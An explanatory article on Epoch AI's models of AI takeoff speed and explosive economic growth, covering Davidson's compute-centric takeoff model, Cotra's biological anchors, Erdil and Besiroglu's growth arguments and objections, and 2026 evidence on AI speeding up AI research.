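# How fast AI could transform the economy: Epoch's takeoff and explosive-growth models

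## The question Epoch asked in 2022 and the growth theory behind it

AI takeoff is the transition from AI that has a modest effect on the economy to AI that can do all, or nearly all, human work. Its speed is how long that transition takes. Suppose AI already does a fifth of the work people get paid for. How long until it can do all of it, and what happens to the world's output in the meantime? Governments, firms and safety researchers would have almost no time to react if the transition took a month, but a whole career if it took fifty years.

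Epoch AI, a research institute that forecasts advanced AI, has worked on three attempts to answer different parts of this question. The takeoff model that Tom Davidson built with Epoch's help in 2023 is about how fast AI's abilities would grow. A 2023 review by Epoch's Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu is about whether output would grow explosively once AI could do everything. GATE, from 2025, models investment and output on the way to that point.

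In *Announcing Epoch*, Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues (2022) had the broader aim of clarifying "when and how" the world would get transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect society as much as the industrial revolution did. They planned to measure trends in machine learning and build quantitative models to predict "when and how fast" AI would arrive. That wording is from the Effective Altruism Forum, and the same sentence on Epoch AI's own site has only "when and how". The site's version mentions takeoff in a footnote, which links to a post by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research on why takeoff speeds matter for AI alignment, and in the biography of one founder, Marius Hobbhahn, who "builds models for AI timelines and takeoff". Epoch revised the biographies after the launch, so that line may have been added later. The caption under the research agenda diagram mentions forecasts of capabilities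 and trends in machine learning, but not takeoff.

How fast AI could transform the economy was a background question for Epoch in June 2022, but it later became more prominent. Davidson, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), advised Epoch from the start, and Open Philanthropy gave the new group $1.96 million. By the time of Epoch AI's *2022 impact report*, the group's stated aim included studying the economic effects of advanced AI.

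### Capability, adoption and output

People use the word "takeoff" for several things that need not happen together. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, it means the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Open Philanthropy's page for the 2023 model doesn't use that definition, because Davidson thought the earlier period mattered more, when AI is still below human level but already hugely important. Within that period, Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) separates capability takeoff, the rise in what AI could do, from "impact takeoff", the rise in its effects on the world. When the effect is growth in actual output, "economic takeoff" is a plainer name.

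How fast AI changes the economy depends on adoption as well as capability. An AI might be able to check and approve prescriptions as well as any doctor, in a country where the law lets only doctors approve them. Output would hardly change, because patients would still have to wait for a doctor. If parliament repealed the law ten years later, much of the effect might arrive within a year or two, and the economic change would look sudden even if the AI's ability had grown slowly. Davidson expects that economic takeoff could be slower or faster than capability takeoff. Regulation and safety worries that ease only over decades would turn a fast capability takeoff into a slow economic one. If adoption delays get shorter as systems become more advanced, the economy could speed up faster than capabilities did.

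Adopting AI doesn't guarantee higher output either. In Davidson's example, the number of human-level AIs grows from 100 billion to a trillion, but GDP might rise by much less than a factor of two, because tasks such as building a house take physical inputs that thinking can't replace.

Statisticians already measure economic output. Davidson uses the time it takes annual growth to rise from 5% to 20%, and also cites a test from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. But such figures lag, perhaps by a lot, and AI could have dangerous abilities well before they show up in GDP. There is no comparable statistic for capability, so Davidson counts tasks, weighted by what people earn doing them. He treats a task as within AI's reach only if organizations that made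 it a priority could profitably fit AI into the work within a year. This definition of capability therefore includes some of the difficulty of adoption, but not the legal barriers.

### Why growth could speed up

Gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. In this literature, explosive growth means GWP at least 30% above its highest earlier yearly level, so a rebound from a slump doesn't count. At 30% a year, GWP would double in 2.6 years instead of about 23, and after a decade it would be nearly fourteen times its starting level instead of about a third higher.

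Growth accelerates when each doubling takes less time than the one before. An economy that grows by 30% every year is growing exponentially, just as one that grows by 3% is, but its growth isn't accelerating because its doubling time stays constant. In the historical series that Davidson uses in the *Takeoff speeds report*, GWP took about 540 years to double around 1500, 223 years around 1820, 83 around 1870 and 33 around 1913. Since then the doubling time has varied between 15 and 31 years. The older figures are very uncertain, and Davidson acknowledges that growth may have been roughly flat for thousands of years and then stepped up around the industrial revolution.

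Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains both the acceleration and its end with the idea of an accumulable input, which is an input to production that people can increase by investing output. Suppose an economy has 100 identical factories that make 100 units in total. Building and staffing another 100 factories doubles output to 200, with no new inventions needed, because all the factories can use the same designs at once. If the level of technology also doubles, each factory makes twice as much, and output reaches 400. Doubling labor, capital and ideas together has therefore quadrupled output. If people invest that output in more of all three, growth accelerates.

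Before about 1880, on this account, labor was accumulable because more output meant more food, and more food meant more people, some of whom had ideas. Then families in the richer countries began to have fewer children even as incomes rose. Investment could still add machines, but higher output no longer led to more workers, and adding machines alone brings diminishing returns. Suppose a 1% rise in capital adds 0.4% to output. Doubling the machines with the same workforce then raises output by 32%, and the next doubling, which costs twice as much, adds only another 32%. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021) gives the example of laptops. A billion excellent new ones would make many workers more productive, but once the world has ten billion, another billion would make little difference because there are not enough people to use them. AI that could do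 any work a person does on a laptop would remove that limit, since investment could then add labor as well as machines.

The other brake is research. In 80,000 Hours' *How quickly AI could transform the world*, a 2023 interview, Davidson put the growth of the scientific workforce at 4% or 5% a year over 80 years. That multiplies it somewhere between 23 and 50 times, and yet technology has advanced no faster, if anything a little more slowly. Semi-endogenous growth theory builds this in: technology advances through research effort, but each advance is harder than the last. In a standard version by the economist Charles Jones, the level of technology A rises with research effort N according to

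dA/dt = δ · A^φ · N^λ

where δ is a positive constant, φ is below 1 and λ lies between 0 and 1. Divide both sides by A, and the growth rate of technology falls as A rises unless N keeps growing. In the long run technology grows r times as fast as research effort, where r = λ/(1 − φ). This r is the returns to research, the percentage gain in technology from a lasting 1% rise in research input. If r were a quarter and research effort grew by 4% a year, technology would grow by 1% a year. If research effort stopped growing, technological progress would fade towards zero.

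Davidson assigned about a 75% probability to theories of this kind explaining the last century's steady growth. On their own, these theories imply that growth will slow, because population growth is slowing. If AI can do the labor in both laboratories and factories, they imply that growth will accelerate. When the numbers of machines and AI workers double, research effort doubles too. With r at 0.25, technology then improves by 19%, so doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2.4. Each machine now produces more, so the same saving rate leads to faster growth and the next doubling comes sooner. The increasing difficulty of finding ideas slows this feedback loop but doesn't stop it. A fixed input such as land could stop it if r were too small to outweigh that constraint.

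All of that supposes AI that can replace people everywhere. Short of that, a great deal depends on how easily plentiful work makes up for scarce work, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Take an economy with two equally important tasks, designing (D) and building (B), both starting at 1, and let output be

Y = (½D^ρ + ½B^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is exactly 1, output is the square root of D times B. If AI multiplies the designing and leaves the building as it was, output becomes:

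| Designing multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| any amount | never above 2 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

With σ at 0.5, unlimited blueprints can never more than double output if the building crews stay the same. Moving all the designers to the building sites would allow output to reach at most four times its original level. In many of the growth models that Davidson examined, explosive growth depends on whether σ between capital and labor rises above 1. He also takes seriously a 2017 model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which a single essential task that nobody can automate is enough to prevent explosive growth. He replies that firms might eventually automate every such task or reorganize their work to do without it, and that even if they didn't, growth could rise a good deal, at least for a time.

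### The forecasts Epoch inherited

Davidson wrote the 2021 report partly to check a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. Cotra had defined transformative AI as AI that drives GWP growth to 20–30% a year, and her draft put its probability by 2100 at about 80%. That forecast would be untenable if economics gave strong reasons to expect 3% growth until then. In the survey Davidson relied on, economists' mean forecast for growth per person was 2.1% a year, and every one of them thought it 90% likely that the average to 2100 would stay below 5%. But the survey had not prompted them to think about advanced AI or asked about outcomes they considered less than 10% likely, and Davidson concluded that economics could not rule out Cotra's forecast.

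The main text of the report gives explosive growth this century a probability above 10%. An appendix has the fuller estimate, about 30%, for a period of more than ten years, starting before 2100, in which output per person grows by over 30% a year. Most of it comes from multiplying three judgments:

- about 45% that by 2080 there is a "virtual worker", AI able to do anything a top human professional could do remotely;
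- 80% that such AI would tend to drive explosive growth if nothing unforeseen got in the way;
- 75% that nothing would.

The product is 27%, and adding a small probability of explosive growth without such AI brings the total close to 30%. Davidson acknowledged that the estimate was imprecise and that on a different day he might have answered 15% or 60%. He gave growth below 1.5% a year a higher probability, about 40%. The 75% seems the least well supported of the three judgments, since he said he had done very little research on bottlenecks.

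He based the 45% mostly on Cotra's work. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra warned that her numbers were still very much in flux, but her method outlasted them. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022), she treated computation as the main constraint on AI and separately forecast how much of it would be needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020 and when a developer could afford that much.

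Cotra measured computation in FLOP, or single floating-point operations, and based her estimates on the brain, which is why people call the method "biological anchors". Her estimate based on what one human brain computes from birth to age 32 was about 10^28 FLOP, and her estimate based on the work of every nervous system since the first neurons was about 10^41. She gave a combined 65% weight to three estimates in between, centered on 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP, which assume a neural network with roughly the brain's processing power. These three differ in how much experience they assume the network needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse, which Cotra named as her largest source of uncertainty.

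The affordability half of the forecast uses effective compute, which is the amount of computing work multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. A developer who spends twice as much, on chips that do twice as much work per dollar, with algorithms twice as efficient, has eight times the effective compute. Cotra assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Until these trends reach their limits, together they multiply effective compute by about 90 every five years. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled the result as a probability of about 15% that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, with a median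 of about 2050.

That is the date when AI crosses a single threshold. The calculation leaves out any work or research done by AI that falls just short of it, although such systems would presumably be earning money and writing code for years beforehand. Davidson's 2023 model also uses effective compute but includes the work of these systems. According to *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, their work means AI reaches the threshold sooner.

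## The 2023 takeoff model: from a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them

Davidson wrote the 2023 report and chose the model's inputs. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch coded the model, ran the simulations and built a website where anyone can change the inputs.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how much more effective compute it takes to train AI for all cognitive tasks than for the easiest 20%. Its basic calculation divides that increase by how quickly developers would get through it, which gives the length of the takeoff.

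A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or in their head. A plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts, but the soldering doesn't. Takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of these tasks (weighted by 2020 earnings) and ends when it could readily automate all of them, which also requires enough chips to run a copy for every worker it would replace. About half of the world's $100 trillion output pays for labor, so the first 20% of tasks are worth roughly $10 trillion a year. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a one-off success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

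Because this is a capability takeoff, it could end in a world where most firms had barely begun to use the AI.

### How the loop works

The simulation moves forward in small steps of time. Each begins with the largest training run in the world, whose effective compute is

E = S × H × D

where S is the efficiency of the algorithms, H is the number of FLOP per dollar and D is the number of dollars the developer spends on computation. The growth rates of S, H and D add up to the growth rate of E.

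E then determines a, the share of tasks AI could do. In Davidson's best guess, AI could do 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP and all of them at 10^36 FLOP, the value of C*. The ratio of these amounts, 10,000, is the FLOP gap, which GATE later reused. Davidson got C* by multiplying Cotra's median of 10^35 FLOP for transformative AI by ten, because doing every task is harder. His report states these amounts for 2020 algorithms, while the website states them for 2022 algorithms.

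AI takes over the tasks it can do, and people move at once to the ones it can't. If AI does half the tasks, people can spend twice as long on the other half. Total output doubles as long as AI keeps up, producing at least as much on each of its tasks as people now do on each of theirs. AI could produce far more than that, because copies are cheap, but the scarce human work limits how much the extra helps. With ρ at −0.5, Davidson's best guess (a σ of two thirds), automation multiplies output by something between

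1/u and 1/u³

depending on how many copies are running. That is 2 to 8 times when AI does half the tasks, 1.25 to 1.95 times at 20%, and 4 to 64 times at 75%. The full model also sets aside some tasks that only machines can do, which lowers the ceiling.

The same arithmetic applies to research, where the extra work improves algorithms and chips:

S ∝ (all software research so far)^1.25

H ∝ (all hardware research so far)^5

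The exponents are the returns to research. Each doubling of total software research produces 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, and each doubling of total hardware research produces five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Higher output also leaves more money for chips. Together, these raise E, so the next training run automates more tasks and the loop starts again.

Davidson also assumes that investors "wake up" once AI could automate 6% of tasks. Human and capital inputs to hardware research then grow by 17% a year instead of 4%. Spending on the largest training run triples each year until that run uses about a tenth of the world's AI computation, and then doubles every three years. This single switch is a crude way to model a boom. Davidson guessed that the wake-up would come around 2034, but within months of the report's release, Scott Alexander wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten that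 this already felt far too late.

### How long takeoff lasts

If effective compute grows tenfold every year, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes four years to cross. If AI raises growth to a hundredfold a year from the halfway point, the second half takes one year instead of two, and takeoff lasts three years. If the pace instead doubles after every order of magnitude, takeoff lasts less than two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛).

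Davidson starts from slower growth, driven by human effort alone. Effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year after wake-up, and by about 0.4 once the largest run can no longer take a bigger share of the world's chips. At these rates, four orders of magnitude take about eight years. Additional bottlenecks in the full simulation raise this to 12 years, and AI's contribution to research and output then cuts it to five.

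The five-year estimate comes from a single set of guesses. Epoch also ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing every input at random from a range around Davidson's best guess. An aggressive variant lowered the median C* to about 10^31 FLOP.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff, main runs (years) | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Length of takeoff, aggressive runs (years) | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
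| Year AI could do all tasks, main runs | 2029 | 2043 | 2100 or later |
| Year AI could do all tasks, aggressive runs | 2027 | 2033 | 2054 |

The median is three years rather than five partly because Epoch excluded combinations of inputs that implied AI could already do more than 1% of the economy's tasks. Most of these paired a low C* with a wide gap, and without them the median gap is 3.3 orders of magnitude. Many runs also assume that AI research is easier to automate than other work, so AI is already doing much of the research when takeoff starts. The takeoff lengths cover only runs that reach full automation before 2100, about 89% of the main set. This probably makes takeoff look a little faster than it should, because it leaves out some of the slowest runs.

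Davidson's personal forecast has the same median but a wider spread, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He thought a sudden jump in capability was more likely than the simulation implied, but he also expected companies to lose time gathering data, deploying AI and moving staff to new work.

The model also estimates the speed of economic takeoff. The median doubling time of gross world product falls from 21 years a decade before full automation to 8.4 years with five years left and 0.7 years in the last year. Davidson thinks this growth is too fast, because the model has no delay between developing an AI and putting it to work.

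### Kokotajlo's inputs

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who then worked at OpenAI, ran the model on the website with a C* of 3 × 10^29 FLOP, about three million times lower than Davidson's. He also doubled the returns to software research to 2.5, which he thought fitted the evidence better, and cut the FLOP gap to 100, since a lower C* leaves less room for a wide gap. With these inputs, AI automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and runaway progress begins in mid-2028.

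Davidson's best guess puts full automation in 2044, and Kokotajlo's inputs move that date about 16 years earlier. They change the speed of takeoff much less. With his inputs, AI probably passes 20% of research tasks in 2025, roughly three years before full automation, compared with a median of 4.3 years for research tasks in the main runs.

Lowering C* mostly affects the date. In the aggressive runs, it brought the median date forward by almost ten years but shortened takeoff by only 1.2 years. Higher software returns affect both the date and the length of takeoff, because each year of research achieves more. Even without AI's help, raising the returns from 1.25 to 2.5 would increase the growth of effective compute from about 0.4 to a little over 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. Narrowing the gap while holding C* fixed makes takeoff faster but delays full automation, because fewer useful systems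 exist beforehand to help with the research.

Returns to software research (r) matter even more once AI does all of that research. If the number of chips is fixed, and doubling the efficiency of the algorithms doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, each doubling of total research takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. That is 16% less time if r is 1.25, 65% less if r is 2.5, and 15% more if r is 0.8. Progress speeds up only if r is above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI research, which run from 1.2 to 1.9, above that threshold but below Kokotajlo's figure.

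### The evidence for the FLOP gap

When Epoch varied each input in turn, only C* affected the length of takeoff more than the FLOP gap did. Yet Davidson found anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible, and the evidence in his *Takeoff speeds report* is a mixture of loose analogies:

- OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 300 times more effective compute to train than GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% of language tasks to all of them, a gap of about five orders of magnitude.
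- On extrapolated trends, language models would master the easiest of a set of benchmarks four or five orders of magnitude before the hardest.
- In the board game Go, four to nine doublings of training computation separate an intermediate amateur from the world's best player, or one to three orders of magnitude.
- People with 10% larger brains score about 4.5 points higher on IQ tests. Stretched a very long way, that suggests a gap of one or two.

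A reviewer objected in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that Go is the wrong kind of evidence. The gap is the distance between the economic tasks that are easiest for AI and those that are hardest, and progress within one game has little to do with that distance. AI had passed the best humans in some fields before it could do anything useful in others. The reviewer also pointed out that several of the figures are lower bounds, so Davidson should have used the largest of them instead of something like an average. The logic seems right to me, and using the largest figure would make the gap wider and takeoff slower.

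The reviewer thought that takeoff would be slower than Davidson forecast if the model was right about how AI improves, but that a new technique the model can't represent might complete the takeoff within a few years.

### Whether one scale can rank every task

Effective compute treats a better algorithm as multiplying compute by the same factor in small and large training runs. The reviewer cited measurements by Droppo and Elibol that contradict this. In their comparison, the advantage of transformers (the design behind current language models) over LSTMs (an older design) grew with the size of the run. If that trend held from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, a fixed multiplier would understate the advantage by a factor of about 150.

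Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, is another awkward case because it changes what a trained model can do without making training more efficient. Davidson allows for part of this. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a math problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. When the simulation lets developers trade training for thinking time like this, full automation comes about five years earlier. Davidson also gave about a 6% chance to a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

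*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) splits the scale into two parameters for AI research. One measures how much more research AI does per unit of computation as technology improves, and the other measures how quickly the share of human-only tasks shrinks. When σ is below 1, making AI more efficient at tasks it already does brings smaller and smaller gains, so a model that combines the two parameters could overstate how long the acceleration lasts.

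The single scale also causes a stranger problem in the website's code, which works out the requirements for every share of tasks from C* and the FLOP gap alone. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more effective compute than Davidson guessed, but doesn't change their mind about the first 20%. They would raise C* to 10^39 and the gap to 10^7:

| Share of tasks AI could do | FLOP, best guess | FLOP, harder final tasks |
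|---|---|---|
| First task | 10^30 | 10^28.5 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |

In the model, the easy tasks become easier without any new evidence about them, and wake-up comes about two and a half years sooner. A critic noticed this and rewrote the code so that the requirements below 20% no longer depended on the gap, and the effect disappeared.

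The same critic disputed one of Davidson's main conclusions, that for a given C* a slower takeoff means earlier full automation. The conclusion holds if the gap widens and nothing else changes. But if takeoff is slow because AI is hard to fit into people's work, AI will probably also contribute less to research, and full automation could come later.

The model omits data and the simulated environments in which AI systems practice tasks. Davidson acknowledged that takeoff would be slower if these took a long time to build up, and faster if they didn't. He also noted that, unlike the other inputs, the supply of high-quality data wasn't doubling every one to three years.

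### Whether research stalls without more chips

Alexander quotes a calculation that shows how much depends on this. It assumes that 20,000 researchers now take two years to double the efficiency of algorithms, or 40,000 researcher-years, and that the work will be 100 times harder by the time AI can do all of it. A doubling would then take four million researcher-years. A developer that had trained such an AI with 10^32 FLOP over four months could use a tenth of the same chips to run 100 million copies, which would finish the doubling within about a month.

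However, the copies need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. Davidson's model includes this constraint, but he had little evidence of how strong it is. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well research labor can replace computation at AI companies, and two versions of its model give opposite answers. In the baseline version, labor and computation are strong substitutes. In the version where researchers must run experiments at the scale of the largest models, σ is close to zero, and 100 million extra researchers with no extra chips would achieve almost nothing.

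The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments reveal what will work in large models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence mixed, because nobody knows whether the compute that experiments need grows in proportion to the compute used in the largest training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a shortage of chips for training new models or running AI researchers could slow progress.

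### Evidence from AI companies in late 2026

By late 2026 there was some direct evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research. Staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They tracked Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

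According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

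If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, it multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.7. In Davidson's formula, that speedup implies AI is doing between 16% and 42% of research tasks. The conversion is crude because it treats one company as typical and assumes benchmark scores rise in proportion to research effort. Still, the range includes the 32% that Kokotajlo's inputs gave for 2026, whereas only about a tenth of Davidson's main runs had passed 20% by then.

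METR's estimate supports the premise that partial automation speeds up research, at least on well-specified tasks. It doesn't settle whether the speed-up will reinforce itself, because progress would also jump if r were below 1 and AI took over a batch of tasks, but would then slow as ideas became harder to find. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* puts the productivity gains to date below the level that would start a runaway process, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

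OpenAI has also measured how coding agents affect its research. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. Agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the company warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with these measures. In November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) again tracked code and experiments, along with OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index, and described the agents' performance as uneven. None of these measures gives the share of research tasks that AI could do, which is the quantity Davidson's model uses.

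People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. If such work made up a quarter of research, AI could multiply research effort by at most 64 under Davidson's formula. The limit would be four if AI produced no more on each of its tasks than people did on each of theirs.

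## Would full automation make growth explosive? Three arguments and nine objections

Davidson's 2023 model ends when AI could do every cognitive task. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, start from roughly that point and ask whether output would then grow by 30% a year. In their July 2024 revision, they call this "about as likely as not" if AI can do most or all of the work in the economy. They give three arguments for explosive growth, each assuming less than the one before, and weigh nine objections.

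### Increasing returns

Once AI can replace workers, labor becomes an accumulable input again. Let d be the percentage rise in output when all accumulable inputs rise by 1% and technology stays the same. In Davidson's factory example, d is 1, but fixed inputs such as land reduce it.

A lasting 10% rise in spending on machines, AI workers and research eventually raises output by about 10 × d percent through the extra inputs and 10 × r percent through better technology. If r + d is greater than 1, output rises by more than 10%, and Davidson's feedback loop accelerates growth. If the sum is less than 1, each round of the loop adds less than the last.

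Erdil and Besiroglu take r ≈ 0.32 from a study of the US economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so growth accelerates if d is above 0.68. With d at 1, the 10% rise in spending eventually produces about 13% more output. But the condition only determines whether growth speeds up or slows down. Growth might still take a long time to reach 30%, or run into a new bottleneck first.

Samuel Hammond, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), objects that such models have a knife edge, where growth fades if returns are slightly below 1 and output goes to infinity if they are slightly above. That is true of a model with capital alone, but adding research lowers the threshold to 0.68, and Erdil and Besiroglu think d is well above that today. Hammond's doubts about r are harder to answer. Bloom's team measured r in an economy with human researchers,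 and Hammond expects it to fall towards zero as research expands, without a major breakthrough. If r fell to 0.1, d would have to exceed 0.9, and a shortage of land might be enough to stop the acceleration.

### More workers, same technology

The second argument leaves technology fixed and relies on how fast people could build AI workers. In this model, a 1% rise in labor adds 0.7% to output and a 1% rise in capital adds 0.3%. Investors put 70% of their money into AI workers, which is the share that makes growth fastest. Using US output, employment and capital in 2019, Erdil and Besiroglu get

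growth rate ≈ 1262 × s × c^(−0.7) − depreciation

where s is the share of output that people save and invest, and c is the dollar cost of adding an AI that does as much work as an average person.

They estimate c at $15,000, assuming that such an AI needs about as much computation as a human brain, for which Joseph Carlsmith's best guess is 10^15 FLOP per second. An estimate of 10^16 raises the cost to $150,000.

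| Cost of an AI worker | Saving rate | Yearly depreciation | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 20% | none | 30% |
| $150,000 | 20% | none | 6% |
| $15,000 | 20% | 30% | about 0% |
| $15,000 | 40% | 30% | 30% |

Erdil and Besiroglu's main calculation treats depreciation as negligible, although their cost estimate assumes that chips last three years. If a third of the AI workforce wears out every year, the last two rows are more realistic. They acknowledge that people would then need to save about 40% of output, and point out that some East Asian countries have saved that much.

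The $15,000 also seems to be the cost of a year's work, but the formula requires the cost of adding a worker. In the paper's example, an Nvidia H100 chip costs $60,000 including three years of electricity and does the work of about 1.6 brains, or $37,500 per worker. Using that figure cuts growth from 30% to about 16% before depreciation.

Cheaper chips could make up for both problems. At the rate of decline that Cotra also assumed, the cost of computation would fall tenfold in about eight years, which would multiply the first term of the formula by five. But the estimate leaves out robots, and a rush to buy chips could raise their price. With a $100,000 industrial robot for every AI worker, growth would be about 7% before depreciation, though many AI workers wouldn't need one.

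Another objection is that people might not buy all the extra output. When the human population doubles, so does the number of consumers, but in this model the same number of people would each have to consume far more. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that in most countries, giving everyone the living standards of the richest residents would multiply output many times without any new technology. They accept that explosive growth would be much harder if AI couldn't speed up research.

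### A one-time jump

Explosive growth might not need full automation, or last. Suppose AI takes over all but a share u of tasks and makes its own part so plentiful that it stops being a constraint. If people move to the remaining tasks, output is multiplied by

u^(−1/(1 − σ))

This is the same ceiling as in Davidson's model, where a σ of two thirds gives 1/u³. The result depends heavily on both inputs:

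| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 1/3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89 times | 400 times | 22,000 times |
| 10% | 32 times | 100 times | 2,200 times |
| 25% | 8 times | 16 times | 100 times |

Whether such a jump counts as explosive depends on how long it takes. A hundredfold rise, spread evenly, means growth of at least 30% a year if it takes less than about 17 years. An eightfold rise must take less than eight years to reach that rate.

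Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument less than the other two. If AI supplied only nine times as much work on each task as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million human-equivalent workers, far too few to produce the jumps in the table.

### The objections

The authors judged how likely each objection was to prevent explosive growth. "Unlikely" means 10% to 33%, and "very unlikely" means 1% to 10%.

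| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict how people train or use AI | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Unlikely |
| Automation happens too slowly | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to use widely | Unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | Very unlikely |
| People prefer goods and services made by people | Very unlikely |
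| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | Very unlikely |
| Physics sets a limit | Very unlikely |

**Regulation.** Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI controls to resemble nuclear arms control, which hasn't stopped nuclear weapons from spreading. Governments could police the largest training runs for a while because these need so much hardware, but better algorithms and cheaper chips would keep lowering that requirement. Erdil and Besiroglu also cite England, which tried from the 1780s to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving. Smugglers got both out anyway, and England gave up in the 1840s.

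That precedent is about keeping a technology from spreading abroad. A law that only doctors may approve prescriptions is easier to enforce, because hospitals operate in the open and a country can keep the law whatever its neighbors do. But to hold down world growth, most large economies would have to keep such laws for decades while others got rich without them.

Hammond thinks growth on this scale would involve massive violations of property rights and a change of institutions. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and once reached about 15%, so explosive growth would only have to double that peak rate. Hammond replies that China started from a much lower base. In his analogy, a person can survive going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but going from 60 to 600 in the same time could be fatal.

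**Land and energy.** By the paper's figures, the sunlight reaching Earth carries about 1,000 times the energy people use, and built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land. Even if efficiency never improved, output could grow nearly a hundredfold before land ran out, which would take 16 or 17 years at 30% a year. That seems a fair answer to how far growth could go, but the paper's evidence on how fast anyone could build the power stations is again mostly China's record.

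They also made a rougher estimate from history. Growth rates have risen by about 1.5 orders of magnitude since the agricultural era, and one serious bottleneck, population growth, has appeared in that time. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth rises tenfold. They settled on a lower figure because d seems well above 0.68 and the stock of AI workers could grow quickly for a while anyway.

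**Slow automation.** Output could rise 10,000-fold without explosive growth if the increase took 80 years, since that averages only about 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt it would take so long, because the widest FLOP gap they consider plausible is ten orders of magnitude, which they think developers would cross in 30 to 40 years.

Even if AI takes over tasks at a slow, steady pace, growth could accelerate sharply near the end. Suppose σ is 0.5 and AI takes over one percentage point of all tasks each year. Under the jump formula, output grows by 2% in the first year and by 4% when people still do half the tasks. When they do only 8%, growth passes 30%, because each additional percentage point frees a large share of workers' time. This acceleration depends on AI taking over the last few tasks as quickly as the earlier ones.

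**Work left to people.** People may keep doing some tasks because AI isn't trustworthy enough to do them alone, or because customers want a person. People still pay to watch human chess players, even though computers play better. Hammond notes that machines can already pour coffee, yet baristas in Washington earn $17.47 an hour because rich customers want human service.

Erdil and Besiroglu guess that 5% to 10% of tasks are like this and set σ at 0.7, so output could rise by a factor of thousands. They worry more about unreliable AI. If a quarter of tasks needed people and σ were a third, output would rise only eightfold, and explosive growth might never happen.

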